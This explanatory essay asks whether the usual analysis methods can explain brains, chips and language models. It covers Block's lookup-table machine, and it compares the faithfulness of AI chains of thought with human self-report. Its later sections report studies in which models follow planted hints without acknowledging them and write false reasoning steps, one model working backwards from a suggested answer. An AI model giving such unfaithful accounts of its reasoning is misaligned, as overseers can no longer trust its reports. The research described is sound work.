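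A team of engineers had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. The team's simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording therefore had complete data, which no neuroscientist has for a brain, and could interfere with any part of the simulated chip.

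They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch parts of the chip on or off, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers. The circuit for addition is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to something like this description.

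They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody was playing, so the chip only started the games up.

### What the analyses found

Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip by fixing one transistor at a time in its "on" state, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
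|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's total.) The chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, because the games are programs that all run on the same transistors. A researcher could still call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". If removing one of them stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two even form a double dissociation. But removing a transistor from an adder presumably stops only the games that need it before their first frame. Another game might also need some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect.

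Neuroscientists also look for neurons that fire most in response to a particular stimulus, and plot the firing rate against the stimulus in a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording did this with transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a "spike". While the chip ran Space Invaders, a small number of transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They plotted five of these, and could tell from the chip's design that none of the five had a direct role in setting the brightness. The link probably arose because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game, which also differed in brightness.

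They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs had almost none, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. In a chip, it can arise from adding two binary digits. One output of the adding circuit is on when exactly one of the two inputs is on. If each input is on half the time at random, knowing one of them doesn't help to predict this output, but knowing both determines it. The correlations showed that the transistors were coordinated, but not what they were calculating.

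Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as a brain scan or a large electrode averages the activity of neurons. The results resembled brain recordings. Faster fluctuations were weaker, roughly following a power law. Some neuroscientists take this pattern as a sign that the brain operates near a tipping point between order and disorder, but a processor is unlikely to operate that way. Different regions of the chip also had their own rhythms, but these were by-products of its calculations.

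The researchers used Granger causality to find out which regions of the chip influence which. This method tests whether a region's activity can be predicted better from its own past and a second region's past than from its own past alone. If so, researchers infer that the second region influences the first. The method correctly linked the decoder to the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and the registers to the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. But in Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A false link like the one in Donkey Kong can arise when two regions follow the same clock and one reacts sooner.

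The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once and described their activity as a weighted sum of a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The chip depends on these signals, but its clock runs the same way whatever the chip is calculating. Jonas and Kording could also recognise the patterns only because they had a list of known signals, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

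### Whether a chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording concluded that the standard analyses may fail to explain the brain no matter how much data researchers collect. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) recounts that The Economist, more bluntly, called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover.

Jonas and Kording admitted that a brain isn't a processor, but thought that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip is much smaller, has only one type of transistor, and does exactly the same thing every time under the same conditions. Engineers also divided it into modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* replies that a researcher could describe a chip one module at a time, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a similar hierarchy.

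*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, argues that a chip is harder to study than a brain because engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer independent. The people who design transistors hardly need to think about video games. A brain develops and learns through gradual changes to its connections that depend on how well the whole system is doing, so its parts can come to track things in the outside world. This would explain why neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to one particular actress and can erase specific memories in animals. Language models also learn by gradual adjustment, and researchers have used similar methods to find many interpretable units in them.

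This is a good reason to take a tuning curve more seriously in a brain or a language model than in a chip, but it doesn't show that such methods are enough. Even the blog's author thinks that neuroscientists can find parts that track something, and sometimes steer behaviour through them, but can't yet thoroughly explain how a brain or a language model produces its behaviour.

The ten seconds of games, which nobody played, are a weaker part of the experiment. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, didn't count them as behaviour, because they reserve the word for what an animal does to survive in its natural surroundings. Jonas and Kording had little choice, since the simulation was too slow for anyone to play. They agreed that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. But they pointed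 out that neuroscientists have the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and many other processes.

### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues thought that better recordings would not have helped. Even with complete data from a whole game and a human player, a researcher would find endless patterns and have no way of knowing which ones matter. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start by studying how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip makes each of these things happen. Krakauer and colleagues want neuroscientists to work in the same order, first analysing a behaviour, then proposing steps that could produce it, and then looking for those steps in the brain. In Marr's terms, neuroscientists should have a hypothesis about the algorithm before they study its implementation.

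They gave several examples of what happens otherwise. Biologists have had a map of every neuron and connection in a small roundworm since 1986 and still can't fully explain how it behaves. Doctors know that people with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they lose dopamine, and that drugs which raise dopamine partly reverse this, but this doesn't explain why losing dopamine slows people down. Behavioural experiments suggested that the patients have lost some of their unconscious motivation to move fast. Later experiments on mice found neurons whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of a movement, and suppressing them made the mice move less vigorously.

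The barn owl is their best example of a hypothesis leading to a mechanism. An owl can locate a sound in the dark partly because a sound from the left reaches its left ear first. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could turn this time difference into a direction. In his model, signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of neurons, each of which fires only when the two signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the neuron that fires is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer. Neuroscientists who knew the idea later found both the delays and the neurons in the owl's brain.

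Gerbils also locate sounds, but they use a different algorithm and circuit. Behaviour had suggested what to look for, but researchers had to study the neurons to find out which algorithm each animal uses. Behaviour would be a limited guide to the chip too. A researcher who watched Donkey Kong for long enough could work out its rules, but those rules are in the program, and a very different processor could run a game with the same rules.

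Some neuroscientists, including György Buzsáki, prefer to start from the brain. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) defended the opposite view against him in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*. For the chip, the source of the hypothesis seems less important than its level of description. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and disable any of them, but they didn't find the mechanism, because none of their analyses tested for a procedure such as addition. They wrote that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

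A researcher with that hypothesis could learn much more from a lesion. In binary, 1 + 1 is 01 + 01 = 10, which requires carrying a 1 from the right-hand column to the next. If a lesion blocks this carry, the circuit should give 0 for 1 + 1 and 2 for 3 + 1, but still give 3 for 1 + 2, which needs no carry. A transistor whose loss caused exactly these errors would very probably be part of the carrying circuit. The experiment with the games could show only that certain games need this transistor to start.

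## Whether reasoning is a behaviour or a mechanism

A researcher can look for an adder in a chip because everyone agrees on what addition is, but people don't agree on what reasoning is. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. This could describe what a system produces, such as a valid proof, or what happens inside the system while it produces the proof. In response to a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would produce the output of reasoning without any reasoning happening inside it.

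### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead them. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models now reliably pass short, controlled tests of this kind.

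Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and therefore play the imitation game badly. He called this a very strong objection, but thought it needn't trouble anyone if engineers could still build a machine that played well.

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) interprets Turing's proposal as a decision to count only behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and argues that AI researchers have inherited this decision in their tests. But Turing also compared his game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared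 to one. Turing thought a machine that could keep this up was doing more than playing back a recording. An examiner who asks such questions uses behaviour to learn about the process behind it.

### A recording with an answer to everything

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a recording that could pass any conversational test of intelligence. He first removed the human judge from Turing's test, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, a program called ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Some people became attached to it. Block therefore considered a stricter definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He called it a capacity because an intelligent person may be paralysed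 or choose to act stupid.

Now suppose that a huge team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is finite, because people can type only so many sentences in an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It does nothing else. Block's argument was:

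1. Such a machine is possible.
2. It could reply sensibly to anything.
3. It would not be intelligent. (Block gave it "the intelligence of a toaster".)
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything isn't enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

The second premise is nearly true by design, but the list has gaps. A machine whose list is a year old can't discuss this week's news. Block answered that an intelligent person who had been on a desert island couldn't either. The machine also fails once a conversation runs past the hour, but the programmers could have prepared for any fixed length, and people can't talk for ever. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, is what matters for judging that it lacks intelligence. If so, Block has not described a machine that behaves exactly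 like an intelligent person. But he could add any missing behaviour to the list, as long as the programmers can write it down in advance.

Most people accept the third premise as soon as they hear how the machine works. Block supported it with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until somebody learns his method. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block thought a computer could still be intelligent in its own right even though people designed it. A machine equipped to learn and solve problems would be using its own intelligence, much as children do even though their parents brought them up.

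He added that his machine would be just as unintelligent if the list had arisen by accident. In that case, the problem is that the processing is too simple. Block admitted that he couldn't say what richer processing intelligence requires, and he thought that Martians whose minds worked very differently from human ones could be fully intelligent. He therefore ruled out one mechanism without specifying which others qualify. Someone who defines intelligence purely by replies can still reject the third premise, but must then accept that a machine that only looks up matching text is as intelligent as the people who wrote the text.

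### The size of the table

The first premise looks like the weakest. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a realistic number for a language model, and a conversation of 1,000 tokens, which is a few minutes of talk. The number of possible strings is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000 \times \log_{10} 50{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}.$$

There are about as many possible strings of 17 tokens as there are atoms in the observable universe, about $10^{80}$. Most strings are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be $10^{1{,}000}$ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens.

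Block knew about this problem. He estimated that there are roughly $10^{1{,}500}$ possible hour-long conversations, assuming 100 sentences and $10^{15}$ meaningful choices for each. He also described a smaller version that stores a single reply to each remark in a branching tree. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences vary in this version, so the tree has $10^{750}$ branches. A smaller vocabulary doesn't solve the problem either. The 850 words of Basic English, a simplified form of the language, still allow about $10^{2{,}929}$ strings of 1,000 words.

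So nobody will build the machine, at least not in a universe like this one. Block replied that he needed it only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If somebody defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus without right angles refutes the definition whether or not anyone has ever drawn one. Block seems right that the machine's physical impossibility is no defence of the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly.

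But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a real system produces its answers. No real system can contain the table, so a long and varied conversation is excellent evidence that the system works some other way. Turing's exam therefore fails as a definition of thinking but can still be a useful test. The test is less reliable for a smaller machine that combines a partial table with tricks like ELIZA's. Block suspected that such a machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble in long conversations.

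Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. But Millière and Buckner point out that the models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text that isn't in their training data, so they are not tables of Block's kind. They could still be doing something not much deeper, such as filling in the gaps between memorised examples.

### Whether good answers count as evidence at all

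Block concluded that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. Some critics of AI seem to make a stronger claim, that good answers are no evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the system to have it. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, calls this the overattribution heuristic, because it is meant to stop people from attributing minds to things that lack them. He finds it in the work of linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who think understanding language requires connecting words to the world, and of cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks real generalisation requires a kind of symbolic representation that neural networks lack.

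To test the rule, Rushing translated it into probabilities. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a system has the ability, $E$ the event that it passes a test, and $A$ the presence of the theoretical feature, such as a connection between words and the world. The rule then has four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(H \mid E) &= P(H)\\
P(H \mid E, A) &> P(H \mid A)\\
P(H \mid \text{not } E, \text{not } A) &< P(H \mid \text{not } A)\\
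P(H \mid E, A) &> P(H \mid E)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line means that passing the test does not, by itself, change the probability that a system has the ability. The second means that passing raises this probability if the system is known to have the feature, and the third means that failing lowers it if the system is known to lack the feature. The last line means that a system that passes is more likely to have the ability if it also has the feature.

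Each line sounds reasonable, but Rushing proved that together they imply $P(A \mid \text{not } E) > P(A \mid E)$. Failing the test makes it more likely that the system has the feature. An invented example with 200 systems shows why:

| | Have the feature | Of these, have the ability | Lack the feature | Of these, have the ability | Total with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 systems that pass | 25 | 20 (80%) | 75 | 15 (20%) | 35 |
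| 100 systems that fail | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 5 (10%) | 35 |

Among systems with the feature, those that pass are more likely to have the ability than those that fail, and the same is true among systems without it. The first line requires the totals to be equal, which is possible only if the feature is more common among the systems that fail. In Rushing's example, anyone who followed the rule would have to become more confident that a rubbish bin connects words to the world after the bin failed to answer a question.

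Rushing thinks the rule goes wrong because it doesn't fit what its supporters believe about causes. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two tossed coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one coin showing tails knows that the other shows heads. The rule treats the ability and the test result like the two coins, and the feature like the bell. But the rule's supporters think the feature helps produce the ability, which helps produce good answers. If so, good answers must be some evidence for both the feature and the ability.

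A critic could make the weaker claim that behaviour is very little evidence of the ability without the feature. Rushing argues that this usually leads to the same absurdity. If passing raises the probability of the ability by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the gap in that probability between systems that pass and systems that fail is $\varepsilon / P(\text{not } E)$. If the rise is one percentage point and 90 per cent of systems fail, the gap is only 1.1 points, so the totals are again almost equal. The gap is large only if nearly every system passes, which is implausible for a difficult test.

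This second argument is weaker than the first, because his proof allows an exception. Suppose that 2 per cent of the systems that pass have the feature, compared with 1 per cent of those that fail, and that no system has the ability without the feature. Among systems with the feature, 90 per cent of those that pass have the ability, as do 20 per cent of those that fail. Then 1.8 per cent of all systems that pass have the ability, compared with 0.2 per cent of all those that fail. A critic with these beliefs can still doubt that a system that passes has the ability, without reaching the absurd conclusion about the feature. But that doubt comes from the critic's low starting probability. Passing is still fairly strong evidence of the ability, which is nine times as common among systems that pass as among those that fail.

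Rushing recommends asking how likely the behaviour would be under each theory of how the system works, instead of applying the rule. If a system does something that a theory made very unlikely, researchers should lose some confidence in that theory. Bayes' rule is used the same way in brain imaging, where the strength of the evidence from an active region depends on how often the region is active for other reasons.

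### What success on a new problem rules out

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two simple systems that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the distance in a table of past observations. The other computes it from the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the time. In their example, the table gets 83 per cent of the test questions right, while the formula gets 76 per cent because it ignores air resistance. Someone who judges by scores would credit the table with the deeper understanding, but someone who examines how the systems work would credit the formula.

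New questions are better than scores at separating the two. Suppose there is no air resistance and the table has entries only for one, two and three seconds (4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres). The table could also come with a procedure for filling gaps, either by drawing straight lines through neighbouring entries or by fitting a parabola through all three:

| Time | Formula | Table alone | Table with straight lines | Table with a parabola |
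|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 19.6 m | 19.6 m | 19.6 m | 19.6 m |
| 2.5 seconds | 30.6 m | no answer | 31.9 m | 30.6 m |
| 10 seconds | 490 m | no answer | 216 m | 490 m |

A correct answer for 2.5 seconds rules out the table alone. The straight lines give nearly the right answer at 2.5 seconds but a badly wrong one at 10 seconds, which is far from the stored entries. The parabola gives the same answers as the formula at every time, so no question about distances can tell them apart. In general, correct answers to new problems rule out recall of stored answers alone, and correct answers to problems far from the familiar ones rule out some ways of extending stored answers, but several mechanisms can still fit both results.

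In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a much harder new problem, the unit distance problem. It concerns points on a flat surface, and how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the most is five pairs, which two equilateral triangles with a shared side achieve. For large numbers of points, the question had been open for decades. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in one attempt. The result excludes some explanations of the model's success and leaves others open:

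| How the model might have found the proof | Does the result exclude it? |
|---|---|
| It repeated a proof from its training data | Yes, because nobody had solved the problem |
| It guessed | Yes, because a long proof is valid only if every step is |
| Separate proof-checking software rejected its failed attempts | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| It adapted and combined pieces of known proofs | No |
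| It explored many routes and dropped those that failed | No |
| It derived each step with general rules of inference | No |

The third row depends on what Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine. When asked whether the proof checker Lean might have verified the results, he answered that people don't use Lean when they reason. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus does use Lean. Because the checker contributes to its successes, they are weaker evidence about the language model alone.

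The last three explanations are compatible with each other, and all three describe things human mathematicians do. Deciding which of them apply would require evidence about the steps the model took. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, and even the original text might not accurately reflect those steps. One proof also can't show how reliable the model is, because that depends on how often it fails on similar problems.

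### What people mean by reasoning

Some people treat reasoning as an ability, which a system has if it can solve a wide enough range of problems that call for reasoning. Similarly, the philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that if a Martian or a robot behaved like a speaker in all the essential ways, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of meaning as we do a person, however different its insides were. An advantage of treating reasoning as an ability is that other minds don't have to work like human ones to count as reasoning. By this standard, the unit distance proof is strong evidence that the model can reason about mathematics, but not that it can reason about everything else.

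Block's machine is a problem for the purely behavioural view, which has to count it as reasoning. Daniel Dennett suggested requiring a system to give sensible replies without the exponential growth that makes the machine's lookup table so big. Block answered that this gives up the purely behavioural view, because it adds a condition on internal processing. He seems to have been right, but the condition is modest. Someone who accepts it can still say that most of the evidence for reasoning comes from what a system does.

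Konigsberg argues that reasoning is a kind of internal process. A correct output could come from breaking a problem into parts and applying principles to each, from matching it to a remembered example, from a superficial cue in the question, or from a process nobody has described well. He thinks only some of these deserve to be called reasoning, so a score can't establish whether a system reasons. Turing had said that people can't observe each other's thoughts either, and politely assume that everyone thinks. Konigsberg replies that people have other evidence about each other, such as shared biology and similar childhoods, that they don't have about machines.

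Konigsberg goes too far when he says that no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish these processes. He proposes such a test himself, which compares problems with a familiar structure and new content to problems with a new structure and familiar content. A system that applies principles should find the first kind easier, and one that memorises should find the second easier. He presents this as a move beyond behavioural evaluation, but the researcher still records only questions and answers. The test works because the two hypotheses predict different mistakes. Where they don't, as with the formula and the parabola, a researcher has to look inside the system.

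Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On his account, a model has learned from many examples what the steps in a solution look like, and it combines similar steps into a plausible result. This would explain why models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where correct answers are easy to check and reward during training. Kambhampati accepts that the models work and calls his account a working hypothesis.

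The unit distance proof doesn't refute the approximate retrieval hypothesis, because a new proof can combine old pieces. But the hypothesis needs a limit on how approximate the retrieval can be. If every success counts as retrieval from something similar enough, no success can be evidence against it. The hypothesis would be much easier to test if it specified how to measure the distance between a problem and the training data, and predicted how quickly accuracy should fall as that distance grows.

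Bubeck prefers to discuss what models can do because he wants them to speed up scientific research. That is a reasonable priority, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But he also said that the model reasons as a human would, which is a claim about the process and needs different evidence. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the process matters in practice too. People want to trust a model's answers in areas where they can't easily check them, and a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail there without warning.

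All of these positions leave open how people reason. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people also match patterns in everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems with two possible answers. One problem asks where a painting is if it was north of Ali before he turned around. It is still north of Ali, as a city would be. But people got 58 per cent right on problems like this about nearby objects and 64 per cent on those about distant places, compared with 71 per cent on all the problems.

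The models tended to find the same kinds of problems hard as people did. For gemma-4-12b, a small open model, the correlation with people across types of problem was 0.89. Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside models and found some neurons that responded to the particular content of a problem, such as the painting, and others that responded to its abstract structure. When they disturbed the neurons, they found that those responding to content were mainly responsible for the match with human answers.

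This is good evidence that pattern matching makes these models resemble people. It is weaker evidence about people, because Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't disturb their neurons and different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent but matched people's answers less well, so the resemblance may not extend to the most capable systems. Still, the results make it harder to argue that being affected by irrelevant details shows, on its own, that a model isn't reasoning. Such details affect people's answers too, and carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. A second group of 70 volunteers often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, and some gave reasons for their wrong answers.

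## Explanations people give of themselves and the written reasoning of AI models

When people explain an everyday choice or an answer, right or wrong, they may be remembering how they reached it, or they may have thought of the reason only when asked. Psychologists have tested such explanations by setting up situations where they know something about the cause of a choice that the person probably doesn't. AI researchers now use similar methods on the text that reasoning models write before they answer.

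### Stockings and faces

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, chose the pair they thought was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

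Nisbett and Wilson thought that people base such explanations on general ideas about what causes what, and not on a memory of the process. They tested this on 152 students with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, and leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage. But 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Students who hadn't read it made closely matching predictions about its effect, so the readers may have been guessing too.

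In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended word, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked to explain their answers, students almost never mentioned the pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly about the pairs, about a third said they had probably been influenced. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with the number of answers the pairs had apparently changed. For example, if 20 in 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair and 10 in 100 say it without the pair, the pair changed about 10 answers. Depending on the word, the number of reported influences ranged from 0 to 244 per cent of the number of changed answers, so some students must have reported an influence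 that hadn't occurred.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the passers-by might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe the decision process. Someone could truthfully report looking at each pair in turn and liking the last one best, without knowing that the order had affected the result. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a psychologist who wants to use the reasons people give to find out why they chose that pair.

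The stockings experiment also couldn't show which people the position had affected, because some would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. To test individuals, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

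People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even including those they later said they had noticed. Most explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those that did as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so they couldn't have been accurate reports of the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, as when someone said they had chosen a solemn woman for her smile. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar experiment with jam and tea, in which shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

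An explanation can be fluent, detailed and confident without being accurate. But these results don't show that people also invent their reasons for ordinary choices, because some people may just have looked at the photograph in their hand and said what was attractive about it.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that some verbal reports are much better evidence than others. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head might say "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, that makes 408". They are only saying what they are already paying attention to, without having to explain anything.

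According to Ericsson and Simon, a report is likely to be accurate if the person was attending to the information at the time and reports it during the task or immediately afterwards. The information should also be in words already, or easy to put into words. The experimenter should ask what went through the person's mind, rather than ask for reasons or a general account of many trials. Reports of movements, images and highly practised skills tend to be incomplete.

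In one experiment, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a picture was the right one, and 20 worked silently. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, although thinking aloud took about 50 per cent longer. In another experiment, people named a pile for each card before placing it, and what they did differed from what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Asking people for reasons is riskier because it can change how they solve the problem. In a puzzle with discs and pegs, people who had to justify each move found more efficient solutions. Later experiments with thousands of people have supported this distinction between thinking aloud and explaining.

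Most of the reports Nisbett and Wilson reviewed didn't meet these conditions. For example, a student who had read only one version of the Updike passage had to guess how the other version would have felt. The two sides agreed on a good deal, since Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results. But an intermediate result is only part of a mechanism. Someone who says "17 times 20 is 340" doesn't reveal how they retrieved or calculated the 340.

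### What the text of a model could show

A chain of thought looks like a record of someone thinking aloud. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write the same steps a person would say, and it writes them before it answers. One difference is that the model's text becomes part of the input for everything it writes next, while a person could probably multiply the numbers without speaking. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for correct answers without checking the text that comes before them. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubted that such training gives models an incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully.

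People who say that a model reasons in its chain of thought could mean that the model gets more answers right when it writes first. They could also mean that the text causes the answer, so that different text would have led to a different answer, or that the text describes the process that produced the answer. In the multiplication, a researcher could change 68 to 78. If the model then answers 418, its answer depends on what the text says. If it still answers 408, it didn't rely on the altered number, although writing may have helped in some other way. Neither result shows why the model split 24 into 20 and 4.

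*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the written steps don't lead to the answer. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, which would make the perimeter 33, but later uses the correct length of 13 without comment and arrives at the correct perimeter of 30.

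Barez and colleagues say that a faithful text must contain steps that affect the answer and must mention all the important causes of that answer. They also require the reasoning to be sound, which seems wrong, because a faithful account of unsound reasoning would also be unsound. They checked 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and estimated that 21.7 per cent relied on the text as an account of what the model was doing, either in their methods or in arguments about safety.

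### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought mentions all the important causes of its answer by adding a cause themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Barez and colleagues describe an early test from 2023 that closely resembles the stockings experiment. Researchers arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on one set of tasks. The models' explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned position.

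In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested reasoning models by adding hints such as "the answer is C" to questions. The models usually chose the suggested answer, often when they would have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

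Hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose it answers C in 10 runs out of 100 without the hint and in 40 with it. The hint then accounts for only about 30 of the 40 answers. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 40, the apparent rate of mention is 25 per cent, but the rate among the 30 answers that the hint changed could be as high as 33 per cent. Nisbett and Wilson made the same correction when they estimated how many students the word pairs had influenced. Their results also suggest checking whether models ever attribute an answer to a hint that made no difference.

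A text that leaves out the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. The psychologist Karl Duncker, quoted by Ericsson and Simon, likewise wrote that a record of a person thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". But chains of thought can also contain false steps. In one case, a prompt asked a trigonometry question and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Researchers who traced the computation inside the model found that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8, so the written steps gave a false account of where the 0.8 came from.

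Models also write unfaithful chains of thought when nobody has planted a hint, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked separately whether the second is longer than the first. If it gives a different kind of argument each time, something other than those arguments is probably influencing its answers. Reasoning models did better than others but weren't entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one multiple-choice test.

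### Changing the text

To find out whether a model needed its written reasoning, which a hint test can't show, researchers cut the text short, add mistakes to it or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. Older tests of this kind mostly treated the text as a whole, but *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each step.

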